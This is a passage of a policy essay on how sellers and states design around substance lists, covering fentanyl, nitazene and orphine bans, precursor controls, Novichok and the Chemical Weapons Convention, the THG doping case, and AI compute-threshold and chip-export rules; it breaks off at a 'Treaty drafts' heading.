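For *Lethal Exchange*, Lohmuller and Cook (2020) collected data on 103 businesses that openly advertised synthetic drugs online. Both are analysts at C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks. The sellers reacted quickly to new restrictions by changing their advertisements or altering the formula so that the product fell outside the controls. Many sold a wide range of chemicals and medicines, so losing one product did not put them out of business. The sample is not representative, because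 the team looked for sellers on the open web and gave priority to those in China.

### What the class bans cover

American diplomats spent years asking China to control all fentanyl variants. President Xi Jinping agreed at the G20 summit in December 2018, during a trade dispute with the United States, and the ban took effect five months later. It covers any compound that differs from fentanyl by one or more of four specified kinds of change to the molecule.

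The United States had acted first. On 6 February 2018 the DEA used its emergency powers to put all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I for two years, and Congress then extended the order several times. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed on 16 July 2025, made the listing permanent. The US definition of the class covers five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. Prosecutors who use it do not have to argue, as they would under the analogue law, that a substance's structure is similar to that of a controlled drug. The Act also gives the whole class the same mandatory minimum sentences as fentanyl analogues, including at least ten years for trafficking 100 grams or more.

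Neither the Chinese nor the US ban on fentanyl variants covers opioids with a different structure, and precursors must be listed separately. When China's ban took effect in May 2019, selling a new fentanyl variant in the United States had already been a Schedule I offence for 15 months, so a decline in variants on the American market could be due to either country's law.

### Parcels from China

US seizures of fentanyl coming directly from China fell from almost 279 pounds (127 kg) in 2018 to about 12 pounds in 2019, according to TalkingDrugs. Felbab-Brown, a drug-policy specialist at the Brookings Institution, puts the fall in direct mail shipments at about 90% in *China and Synthetic Drugs Control* (2022), which draws mainly on 94 interviews with officials, diplomats and other experts.

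These falls are too big to have started on 1 May, because at the 2018 rate, seizures would have totalled about 93 pounds in the first four months of 2019. Felbab-Brown dates the drop from Xi's announcement in December 2018, before the new rule existed. The fall from 279 pounds to 12 is unlikely to be due to chance, although a few large parcels can distort such totals. Lohmuller and Cook also warn that seizures are only a fraction of trafficking attempts and may not follow the main trends.

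Closer checks on the mail probably also contributed to the fall in seizures. The STOP Act, a 2018 US law, required the postal service to obtain advance electronic data on every package from China, and the Chinese authorities agreed to monitor their own post more closely. Better screening should catch more parcels, so it would reduce seizures only if it deterred sellers from using the post.

Ordinary fentanyl was controlled before 2019, which is another reason to doubt that the class description alone caused the drop in parcels. A company posting it to Ohio in 2018 was already breaking Chinese law, but after the ban it was more likely to get into trouble. Chinese agencies ran an intense campaign in 2019 to tell the chemical industry about the new rule, and Felbab-Brown's interviewees saw the drop in parcels as a sign that orders from the top of the Chinese government often take effect quickly.

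The interviewees saw much less evidence of punishment. The best-known case is the conviction of nine people in Hebei province, which grew out of intelligence the DEA supplied in 2017. The interviewees could not name other prominent prosecutions under the 2019 rule, though they said foreigners can see very little of what Chinese police do. Inspections of drug factories peaked in 2017 and then declined. Even so, direct trafficking to the United States had not recovered by 2022. Felbab-Brown concludes that a Chinese listing significantly affects sellers even without robust enforcement.

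In early 2019 it was easy to find fentanyl for sale on ordinary websites. C4ADS researchers found that these advertisements became much rarer after May and that sales moved to the dark web, which can only be reached with special software. Sellers there often steered customers towards unlisted precursors or opioids outside the fentanyl family. This is the most direct evidence that the ban caused displacement, because the researchers could see the same sellers recommending substitutes.

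### From fentanyl to its precursors

Chinese producers and traders turned to supplying precursor chemicals to groups in Mexico, which made fentanyl and smuggled it into the United States. In March 2021 Matthew Donahue, a senior DEA official, said that Chinese traffickers had virtually stopped making fentanyl variants and now concentrated on precursors. The final drug was the same as before and just as illegal, but production had moved to Mexico.

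The trade in precursors was older than the ban, however. The UN had put the two most common ones, NPP and 4-ANPP, under international control in 2017, and China listed them in January 2018. US deaths from fentanyl smuggled through Mexico had begun to rise as early as 2013. In 2018 police arrested Indian and Mexican nationals with several kilograms of fentanyl linked to an Indian factory. The ban therefore sent more business to an existing route, which made the switch easier.

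Once China had listed NPP and 4-ANPP, traders started the familiar race again with the ingredients. They moved to unlisted chemicals such as 4-AP, and later to "pre-precursors", the chemicals from which others make the precursors. Governments followed some way behind:

| Precursor | UN decision | Control in China |
|---|---|---|
| NPP, 4-ANPP | 2017 | January 2018 |
| 4-AP | 2022 | September 2024 |
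| 4-piperidone, 1-boc-4-piperidone | March 2024 | July 2025 |

UNODC's *China* (2025) records the last of these steps, which came 16 months after the UN vote. Mexico listed 4-AP in May 2021, more than three years before China did. Until then, a Chinese company could sell it without breaking Chinese drug controls, although its Mexican customer needed permission to receive it legally.

The sellers made little effort to hide. In September 2019, almost 30 companies had over 100 listings for a single fentanyl precursor. By December 2021, Felbab-Brown found what appeared to be thousands of advertisements in Spanish, and in some of them the sellers boasted that they could clear Mexican customs. When foreign journalists asked about unlisted chemicals, Chinese police said they could not act against the sales but would warn the companies.

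A class-wide ban on precursors would be harder to write than one on fentanyl variants. The variants have few legitimate uses, so a government can ban thousands of them without hurting much of its industry. Many pre-precursors are ordinary industrial chemicals that pharmaceutical companies also buy, and controls further up the supply chain affect more lawful customers. Violations of China's precursor rules often bring only administrative penalties, such as confiscation of the goods.

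China has since used other methods alongside the list. Yang (2026) reports in *China, US keep drug control on a steady track* that China issued notices in November 2025 and May 2026 warning exporters to comply with the law, and that customs and postal services tightened their checks. Chinese authorities seized 550.6 tonnes of precursors for all kinds of drugs in 2025. This shows that police are active, but nobody can tell whether the trade has shrunk without knowing how much got through.

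Production also moved to India, which has a large chemical industry and looser rules. TalkingDrugs describes Indian manufacturers shipping fentanyl and its precursors in mislabelled packages. If China tightens controls, Mexican buyers can buy from India instead.

### From fentanyl variants to nitazenes

Nitazenes have been on the rise since 2019 and have largely replaced fentanyl variants in Europe, according to EUDA. These opioids do not share fentanyl's core structure, so the 2019 ban does not cover them. Chemists described them in the 1950s and 1960s, and many are much stronger than heroin. By the end of 2025, European laboratories had identified 25 nitazenes, and at least 21 EU countries had reported one.

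The ban may have affected North America and Europe differently because Mexican groups supplied North America with fentanyl at scale, while nobody did the same for Europe. Customers in Estonia or Britain who had bought variants from China could not simply switch to a Mexican supplier, so Chinese sellers who wanted to keep them needed another opioid that they could still send by post. This is an inference from the pattern of supply.

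Nitazenes reach many users as fake medicines, chiefly tablets that imitate the painkiller oxycodone. The number of such tablets found in Europe has grown very fast:

| Year | Nitazene tablets found |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 380 |
| 2023 | 23,000 |
| 2024 | over 50,000 |

Ten countries contributed to the 2024 figure. The market may not have grown 130-fold, because one large seizure can account for much of a year's total and laboratories have become better at looking for nitazenes. Seizures of nitazene powder fell from 10 kg to 7 kg in 2024, but a nitazene dose is so small that a few kilograms of powder can make a very large number of tablets. The move from powder to tablets also matters because people who buy what they think is a painkiller may have no tolerance to opioids.

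Ben Westhoff, a journalist who has investigated the fentanyl trade, told TalkingDrugs that the ban pushed Chinese producers towards nitazenes as well as precursors. The dark-web conversations support his account of the early substitution, but the tablets fit it less well because they did not appear in large numbers until 2023, four years after the ban. The ban made opioids outside the fentanyl family more attractive, but sellers were already offering some, such as U-47700 and MT-45, well before 2019.

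Fentanyl and its variants did not disappear from Europe either. In 2024, carfentanil, an extremely potent variant, was found in 25% of the seizures of new opioids, almost as often as the most common nitazene. Bulgaria recorded more than 100 deaths involving fentanyl in 2024 and 2025, and investigators have not identified where the drug came from, according to EUDA's *Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026). Authorities in Spain and the Netherlands seized 30 kg of a fentanyl precursor in 2024, but they don't know whether it was meant for use in Europe.

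### From nitazenes to orphines

China treated nitazenes much as it had treated fentanyl variants, first listing them by name and then banning the whole class. TalkingDrugs' *Will China’s Nitazenes Ban Work?* counts seven listings between 2013 and 2024, while EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* counts ten. In July 2024 China added 46 substances of various kinds to its list. Wang's (2025) *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances* reports that Shan Yehua, an official of the national narcotics commission, explained a year later that new substitutes had since appeared. China's ban on nitazenes as a class took effect on 1 July 2025. Britain had introduced its own in January.

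Marthe Vandeputte, who studies the pharmacology of nitazenes, considered China's nitazene ban fairly comprehensive and thought it could work against those drugs. She expected the market to find something else, and named the orphines as a likely candidate. Jason Eligh, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, thought that makers might export precursors, as they did after the fentanyl ban. He also pointed out that nitazenes are harder to synthesise than fentanyl, so criminal groups might find it easier to switch to another family of drugs than to set up their own nitazene production.

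So far the evidence favours Vandeputte's forecast. EUDA has preliminary signs that the ban may substantially reduce the supply of nitazenes to Europe, and reports of orphines have risen. Eleven European countries have detected cychlorphine, the most common orphine in the UN's records, and six have detected the related drug spirochlorphine. Between June 2024 and January 2026, five EU countries reported 18 deaths and five non-fatal poisonings with confirmed exposure to orphines, mostly to cychlorphine. A laboratory found the drug in each case, but it may not have been the sole cause of death.

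UNODC's *The emerging threat of cychlorphine* (2026) counts another 78 deaths, all in the United States and Britain, so the two totals don't overlap. Most of the people who died had also taken other drugs. In mice, cychlorphine depresses breathing at lower doses than fentanyl does. Standard test strips and routine urine tests are not expected to detect it, so users are at greater risk and the true number of deaths is probably higher.

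The orphines appeared before China's nitazene ban, although UNODC and EUDA connect the two. The UN had detected orphines since 2019, and one, brorphine, came under international control in 2022. Cychlorphine and spirochlorphine reached the EU's early warning system in 2024. That year European authorities seized over 5 kg of powder containing orphines, compared with 7 kg of nitazene powder. UNODC itself dates cychlorphine's growth from 2024, particularly in North America, where nitazenes had never displaced fentanyl.

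China's item listings of 2024 might explain why the shift to orphines began before the 2025 ban. EUDA had warned that controls on ten nitazenes could redirect the market towards other opioid families. But those listings took effect in July 2024 and EUDA's count of orphine deaths begins in June, so suppliers must have had the substitute ready, much as HHC's makers had its relatives ready before the UN listing. The 2025 ban seems to have sped up a change that was already happening. Monthly counts of nitazenes and orphines before and after July 2025 would be needed to measure by how much, and the published totals are not broken down that way.

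By summer 2026 China still had no class ban on orphines. Its control list covered 412 named substances and three whole classes: fentanyl variants, synthetic cannabinoids and nitazenes. The 16 substances it added on 1 July 2026 were mostly stimulants and anaesthetic-type drugs, and none was an orphine, according to ChemRadar's *China Adds 16 Substances to Catalogue of Controlled Non-Medical Narcotics and Psychotropics* (2026). One of them was NEP, which the EU had controlled six months earlier. Germany's law already covers a group of orphines, and the ACMD has recommended a class description for Britain. In spring 2026 EUDA began reviews of cychlorphine and spirochlorphine, which will help the European Commission decide whether a formal risk assessment is needed.

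### Did the Afghan opium ban open the market?

Most of Europe's heroin comes from Afghan opium, and the Taliban banned poppy cultivation in April 2022. Nitazene tablets multiplied over the next two years. If this were mainly because dealers were replacing scarce heroin, heroin should have become harder to find in Europe, and nitazenes should have spread most where the shortage was worst.

Heroin has not run short. Afghan opium production fell sharply, but traders had large stocks, which EUDA estimates at about 12,000 tonnes in 2025. Pakistan has also become a source, and satellite images suggest that farmers in its Balochistan province grew over 9,000 hectares of poppies in 2025. EUDA calls heroin availability in Europe relatively stable and considers a shortage less likely in the short to medium term. Dealers may still have expected a shortage and tried nitazenes as a precaution, or mixed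 them into heroin to stretch it. But nitazenes arrived in Europe three years before the Afghan ban, so the ban can't explain the start of the change.

The Afghan opium harvest could matter more in future. If opium stocks run down, synthetic opioids could fill the gap in some countries, and the effect of a Chinese ban would then depend partly on that harvest.

### Did deaths move with the policy?

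In 2018, the last full year before the Chinese ban, about 47,000 Americans died of overdoses involving opioids. In the 12 months to September 2021, 78,388 did. Direct shipments from China had almost stopped during those years, so the epidemic could clearly continue without them. The rise doesn't prove that the ban was useless or made things worse, because Covid-19 disrupted people's lives and treatment in the same period, and fentanyl had been spreading through the heroin supply since 2013. Nobody knows how many people would have died if the direct shipments had continued.

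U.S. overdose deaths began to fall in 2023. The death rate dropped by almost 30% between 2022 and 2024, largely because fewer people died from fentanyl, according to SHADAC's *U.S. Overdose Death Rate Dropped Nearly 30% in Two Years*. Jennings (2026) reported in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* that deaths were another 12% lower in the year to March 2026 than in the year before, but rose in 430 counties. In November 2026 the White House announced that deaths were about 41.5% below their peak and at their lowest level in roughly a decade.

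The White House attributed the fall in overdose deaths to border security and action against traffickers over the previous 18 months. According to WGCU's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026), deaths had been falling for at least 39 months and had dropped by about a third by the time President Biden left office in January 2025. Nabarun Dasgupta, who studies street drugs at the University of North Carolina, saw the first declines in some regions and groups as early as 2021. He found that the steepest national fall lasted from early 2024 to the spring of 2025.

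The timing makes the 2019 class ban an unlikely cause of the national decline, which started four years later. Controls on precursors are a more plausible contributor, because the steepest fall followed Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2023 to resume cooperation on drugs. Dasgupta, Felbab-Brown and other experts include the disruption of chemical supplies among the likely reasons, along with wider access to healthcare and naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. But the decline began before the agreement. China listed 4-AP in September 2024, in the middle of the decline, and the two piperidones in July 2025, after the steepest part was over. Because naloxone, treatment and supply changed at much the same time, dates alone cannot show how much each contributed.

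In England and Wales, by contrast, nitazenes were linked to 195 deaths in 2024, almost four times as many as in 2023, Reuters reported. Better testing may account for part of the increase, as coroners had more reason to ask for nitazene tests after the first outbreaks. No annual figure yet covers the period after Britain and China banned nitazenes as a class in 2025, so it is too early to judge whether the bans reduced the harm.

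Potent synthetic opioids still account for a small share of drug deaths across the EU. At least 7,600 people died directly from drugs in 2024, and nitazenes were not prominent among these deaths except in some Baltic countries, according to EUDA's *Drug-induced deaths* (2026). Ireland had poisoning outbreaks in 2023 and 2024, and France had one in 2023. Laboratories may miss some cases, but the EU has had nothing like the American death toll from fentanyl.

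### Success or displacement?

The Chinese government has a good case on its own terms, since direct exports of finished fentanyl collapsed after the ban and did not return. China has no significant fentanyl problem at home, and its government presents the ban as a favour to the United States. In June 2026 Wei Xiaojun, the head of the Ministry of Public Security's narcotics bureau, called the cooperation with the United States a "hard-won achievement". China has long held that Mexico is responsible for preventing the conversion of precursors into fentanyl.

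Westhoff says the ban's main effect was displacement, which he describes as a constant game of whack-a-mole. An international diplomat told Felbab-Brown that the United States had hoped to "schedule its way out of the opioid epidemic" and had failed. A US congressional commission similarly concluded in February 2022 that enforcement alone could not permanently stop the supply of illicit fentanyl.

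Felbab-Brown agrees with parts of both accounts. She finds that the Chinese listing deterred sellers and raised barriers for new ones but was not enough to stem the flow of opioids to the United States. She expects treatment and other domestic US measures to do more. She still favours controls on supply, because even a partial and temporary disruption can save lives in an epidemic this deadly.

Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of the ban. Its defenders judge it by what Chinese companies sell, and the record there is strong. Critics ask whether American users could still buy fentanyl, and they could. But the displacement argument often treats Mexican production as equal to the Chinese production it replaced. Moving production to Mexico took time and money, and it gave police there new laboratories to raid. Whether the move also made fentanyl cheaper or more plentiful in the long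 run is hard to know, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Chinese laboratories had stayed in the business.

In 2025, some legal scholars in China proposed international conventions that would use the same class descriptions in every member state to ban all fentanyl variants, or all nitazenes. The conventions would also tighten the rules on pill presses. Uniform bans would make it harder to move production to a country with weaker laws, such as India, which had listed only two nitazenes when China banned the class. TalkingDrugs objects that governments would need a new convention for each drug family. Negotiators would have been working on the nitazenes while orphines, another family, were already on sale.

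## Have chemical-weapon and doping lists been outrun too?

In 2018 attackers in England used a nerve agent that was not on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2003 American athletes were taking a steroid that drug-testing laboratories did not know existed. Both lists had gaps, but neither product was legal, because the rules behind the lists also prohibit substances the lists don't name. The lists of chemicals used to make amphetamine and MDMA work more like drug schedules, and makers have designed around them much as sellers of HHC did.

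### What the chemical-weapons schedules do

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it. Under Article II, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. A waterworks can lawfully hold chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when soldiers load it into a bomb.

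The treaty also has three schedules of chemicals, which "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, 2019). They identify chemicals for verification, which consists of declarations that governments file and the inspections that follow. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic chemicals that anyone is known to have developed or used as weapons, and their most important ingredients.

### The Novichok agents and Salisbury

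"Novichok" is the popular name for a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists allegedly developed from the 1970s. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that writers had for years described them as more toxic than the agents in Schedule 1. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the claims in 2011 but could not verify them, and published accounts disagreed about what the molecules were. The schedules stayed as they were in 1997.

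On 4 March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain told the OPCW that Russia was very probably responsible, either deliberately or by losing control of its stock. Russia denied involvement. At Britain's request an OPCW team took its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. On 30 June the same agent poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury. Dawn Sturgess died, and her partner Charlie Rowley survived with lasting damage to his health, according to ITV News' *Novichok added to banned list of chemical weapons after Salisbury poisoning* (2019).

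The attack was unlawful even though the schedules did not list the agent. Britain accused Russia of using a chemical weapon and of failing to declare its development programmes, and neither accusation depended on the agent being listed. But whoever held the agent had some practical advantages. Laboratories did not have to declare themselves merely because they worked with Novichok agents. When the OPCW's scientists reviewed the subject in 2018, they found no verifiable data on the agents' toxicity, on medical treatment or on suitable protective equipment. The lack of data could have delayed doctors and investigators, but the British government publicly identified the agent as a Novichok eight days after the attack.

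It is also unclear whether anyone designed these agents to stay off the list. The Soviet Union developed them before the convention took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Governments negotiated most of the treaty during the 1980s, so Soviet chemists may have known roughly which agents it would name, but Kelle offers no evidence that this guided their work. Secrecy is a simpler explanation for the agents' absence from the list, since negotiators could hardly include chemicals that nobody outside the programme could describe.

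### The 2019 amendment

Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules a month after the Salisbury attack. Two weeks later, Russia itself recommended that the OPCW's Director-General draft a change. But under the treaty, the process starts only when a member state formally proposes a change, and none did until October.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1 |
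| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits its own proposal, with five groups |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council approves the first proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects Russia's |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the approval and Burundi to the rejection |
| 27 November 2019 | The annual conference of member states adopts both proposals, without one of Russia's five groups |
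| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

The change took effect 600 days after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack. The last 180 days were a fixed notice period that began when the OPCW notified governments on 10 December 2019, according to its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Without the April objections, the first proposal could have taken effect roughly eight months sooner.

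Both proposals covered the Salisbury agent, and there was little disagreement about it, according to CBW Events. The dispute was over the fifth group of chemicals in Russia's proposal. OPCW staff found that this group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Council voted down the whole proposal because of it. Russia eventually dropped the group, and the conference adopted the rest together by consensus.

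The conference added four entries to Schedule 1, three describing families of chemicals and one naming a single compound. Kelle calculates that one family description of the kind added in 2019 covers about 300 billion possible molecules. Governments could accept such breadth because hardly anyone had a lawful use for the chemicals. Australia's safeguards office (ASNO) consulted industry and found no past or present interest in making or using them, according to its *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. A description that broad would be much harder to justify for chemicals in everyday industrial use.

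The amendment gave inspectors new work and required governments to declare when their laboratories handled the newly listed agents, for example to develop detection methods. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist at the University of Leeds who attended the conference, told reporters that the OPCW could now "keep tabs on these chemicals" (The Wire). The OPCW has since added test data on some of the agents to the database that laboratories use to identify chemicals.

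### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the amendment took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. Germany, where he was later treated, asked the OPCW for help, and OPCW laboratories found a Novichok nerve agent that none of the schedules covered, despite the new family descriptions. Kelle concludes that no list, however long, will ever be complete.

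The poisoners may simply have used the agent they had, rather than choosing it because it was unlisted, and the attack breached the convention either way. The missing entry also did not stop other governments from holding anyone to account. Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts, but it never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. The next month 55 states repeated the request. The convention allows a challenge inspection, in which one member demands that inspectors visit a site in another, but the governments had not asked for one when Kelle was writing.

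Kelle also thinks the family descriptions are hard to use in practice. A chemist can compare a molecule with the text of a schedule, but many officials who enforce the convention aren't chemists and need a list of names. Software could do the comparison for them, though governments would first have to agree on how to test and approve it. Kelle also wants member states to reaffirm that the general-purpose criterion covers assassinations as well as wars, since negotiators in the 1980s were mainly thinking about armies.

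### THG and the similarity clause

On 5 June 2003 an anonymous caller told the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) that Victor Conte, who ran a California company called BALCO, was supplying athletes with an undetectable steroid. A used syringe arrived the next day. The University of Bristol's *THG* identifies the caller as Trevor Graham, an athletics coach whom the US Olympic Committee later barred indefinitely from its facilities.

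USADA sent the residue to Don Catlin's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Within two weeks his team found an anabolic steroid it had never seen. In July the team worked out its structure and named it tetrahydrogestrinone, or THG. USADA said normal testing would not have detected it. The team then developed a urine test and found THG in samples from athletes whom earlier tests had cleared, as Rayburn (2003) reported in *Head of UCLA lab discovers previously untraceable steroid*. By 23 September, 110 days after the call, five athletes had tested positive.

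The athletes could pass a drug test while using THG, but the drug was still prohibited. Sport's rules at the time already covered steroids related to the named ones, and USADA stressed in its announcement that THG was similar in structure to other prohibited steroids. The World Anti-Doping Agency's Prohibited List, which sets the rules for most international sport, likewise names many anabolic steroids and then adds other substances with a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect.

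The anti-doping clause resembles the US analogue law, but American courts mostly require similar structure, whereas under the clause either similar structure or similar effect is enough. It applies only within a category such as anabolic agents, which limits its reach, but the section on stimulants still needs an express exception for caffeine. The list also bans any drug that no government health authority has approved for treating people, even if it resembles no listed drug.

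Vagueness causes less trouble in sport than in criminal law. Athletes accept the rules as a condition of competing, the usual penalty is a suspension, and a positive test is normally enough without proof of intent. Panels suspended several athletes over THG without waiting for a new entry on the list. The British sprinter Dwain Chambers received two years in February 2004, and the American runner Regina Jacobs accepted four years that July. Some cases did not need a positive test. An arbitration panel found that Michelle Collins had taken THG and other drugs to evade the tests of the time, and suspended her for eight years, later cut to four.

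USADA had to teach other laboratories what to look for, so it commissioned a reference sample from an Australian laboratory and asked a chemist at the University of Minnesota to check the structure independently. In late October 2003 every accredited laboratory received the reference material and the test method.

The weak point was finding the drug. In the Los Angeles Times' *Breaking the Code*, Catlin called THG the "first living proof" that chemists were designing steroids to beat the tests. His laboratory needed a tip from inside the sport and a few drops of the drug to identify it. The case shows that the similarity clause works once somebody identifies the drug, but not how many others went unidentified.

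### Designer precursors for amphetamine and MDMA

Makers of amphetamine and MDMA use designer precursors to avoid controls on the usual ingredients. The UN drug-trafficking convention of 1988 lists precursors in two tables. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 independent experts, recommends additions, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on them.

An illicit drug maker gains a good deal by using an unlisted precursor, because governments can ask for advance notice of shipments of listed chemicals, while notice of unlisted ones is voluntary. Traffickers increasingly buy precursors on ordinary websites, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025). In the year to November 2024, governments reported more than 500 incidents involving 147 chemicals through the Board's system, and only 18 of the chemicals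 were in the UN tables. Some of the others may still have been illegal to trade, because about 50 countries control extra chemicals under national law. The figures also count chemicals, not quantities, so they don't show how much of the trade was in unlisted chemicals.

INCB learns which substitutes are in use mainly from governments, whose reports are patchy. Only 81 of the 191 countries in the convention filed their 2023 data on time. By November 2024, 115 had filed, and only 33 of those explained how traffickers had obtained or used the chemicals. A substitute can therefore spread for some time in non-reporting countries before the Board has enough evidence to recommend listing it.

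For 2023, governments reported seizing almost 56 tonnes of BMK glycidic acid and its esters, a family of amphetamine precursors, and almost 45 tonnes of the equivalent family for MDMA. INCB estimates that the seized chemicals could have made about 15 tonnes of amphetamine or methamphetamine and 17 tonnes of MDMA.

In 2022 the Commission encouraged governments to control groups of related chemicals as well as individual ones. The Board did this in November 2023, recommending controls on 16 designer precursors from the two families together, to anticipate makers who swap a controlled chemical for a close relative (UN Information Service (2023)). The Commission agreed on 19 March 2024, and the listing took effect on 3 December. With two fentanyl precursors added the same day, the number of internationally controlled precursors rose from 33 to 51.

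However, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs did not adopt a class-wide description. Its *Report on the sixty-seventh session* (2024) records a separate decision for each of the 16 chemicals and two more to group them in footnotes. Any ester not named remains outside the tables. The negotiators of 1931 were bolder and covered the other esters of morphine with a single phrase.

The United States has gone further than the UN for the amphetamine family. A DEA rule controls BMK glycidic acid "and its esters" without naming each ester, so it also covers esters that nobody has sold yet. But the final rule appeared only in April 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), about 16 months after the narrower UN listing took effect.

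No published figures yet show whether the UN listing worked. INCB's report covers the period up to November 2024, just before the change, but it records one sign of movement further up the supply chain. Authorities seized ingredients for making a chemical in the amphetamine family from an industrial-scale methamphetamine laboratory in South Africa. This was the first such case reported to the Board, so it may be an exception.

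The EU still adds precursors individually. EUDA (2026) announced controls on nine more, starting 18 September 2026. Eight are used to make cathinones and one to make amphetamine.

### What a new entry can and cannot do

When a list defines the offence, a new entry normally applies only from the day it takes effect. People can keep selling HHC or an unlisted precursor until then. They may be breaking other laws, but the later listing doesn't make those sales drug offences. Chambers had no such protection, because THG was already prohibited when he took it. Similarly, Britain could accuse Russia of using a chemical weapon 27 months before the amendment took effect.

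The Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted purposes, so governments have to show what somebody intended to do with a chemical. That is easy after a poisoning but difficult before one, because a toxic chemical in a warehouse may have many lawful uses. Inspectors also have no routine reason to ask about a chemical that isn't on one of the Convention's schedules. The schedules therefore matter most before an attack. Even a complete list would be of limited use against a government that hides its weapons programme, since that government would presumably leave listed agents out of its declarations too.

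A customs officer with a drum of unlisted powder faces the same difficulty, having to decide quickly without knowing what the buyer will make. The purpose of designer precursors is less doubtful, though, because hardly anyone has a lawful use for them. The European Commission's *Commission cracks down on chemical supply behind illegal drugs production* recognises only innovation and research as legitimate uses. The existing system of listing individual substances has run into trouble as drug markets change, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In December 2025 the Commission proposed a regulation that would ban certain designer precursors and speed up the listing of others, according to eucrim's *Fight against Drugs*.

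The same approach would not work for the ordinary industrial chemicals that drug makers also buy. For those, INCB runs a voluntary notification system, which 42 governments were using in 2024.

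## What do AI rules list, and who has designed around them?

Most rules on artificial intelligence set a numerical limit, such as the amount of computing used to train a model or the speed of a chip, and apply to anything above it. Few name a product. The best-documented case of a company designing around such a limit is that of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China, and within weeks Nvidia was selling a chip there that fell just outside the limits. The government changed its measure a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new limits.

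### Rules on AI models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or so widely used that they could cause serious harm across the Union. These providers must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Article 51* (text as amended to July 2026) presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations.

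A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* sets out. But it can contest the classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold therefore mostly determines whether the provider has to show that a model does not belong in the group or the Commission has to show that it does. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

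The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. But the duties come from the classification, so a model missing from the list is not exempt, much as a nerve agent missing from the chemical-weapons schedules is still a chemical weapon.

California and New York set a higher threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the computing used for later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act has similar thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A start-up that trains a huge model before it has many customers would not face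 the heavier duties.

The federal government briefly had its own control on models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make a model work. The government never enforced the rule and removed the control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

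### Names, numbers and descriptions

The closest American equivalent of a drug schedule is the Entity List, which names foreign companies that US exporters may not supply without a licence. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 names in all, according to its *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022). Like a list of molecules, a list of companies can be avoided, in this case by ordering through a new or unlisted company. BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so it began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. This works like a class-wide drug ban because it covers subsidiaries that don't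 exist yet.

What it means to be outside the list depends on the rule:

| Rule | What it singles out | What is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Named companies | A company the list does not name, unless another rule covers it |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, and others with equivalent capabilities or impact | A model below the number that also lacks such capabilities |
| California and New York laws | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | A smaller training run or, for the heavier duties, a smaller company |
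| US chip controls | Chips above set levels of performance and density | A chip below those levels, unless BIS requires a licence for it individually |
| US data-centre control (2026) | Large amounts of computing power provided to companies based in China and certain other countries | A smaller amount, or a customer with no parent company in those countries |

A named company knows that the rule applies to it. A chip designer can calculate whether a chip falls under a numerical limit, which is why such limits are easy to design around. A developer whose model is just under the EU threshold cannot be sure that the rule won't apply, because the Commission may still designate the model.

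There is no well-documented case of a developer limiting a training run to stay under 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Such a case would be hard to recognise, since outsiders usually have to estimate training compute and a developer may have other reasons to train a smaller model. But chip makers publish their products' speeds, so anyone can compare a chip with the limits for chips.

### Treaty drafts

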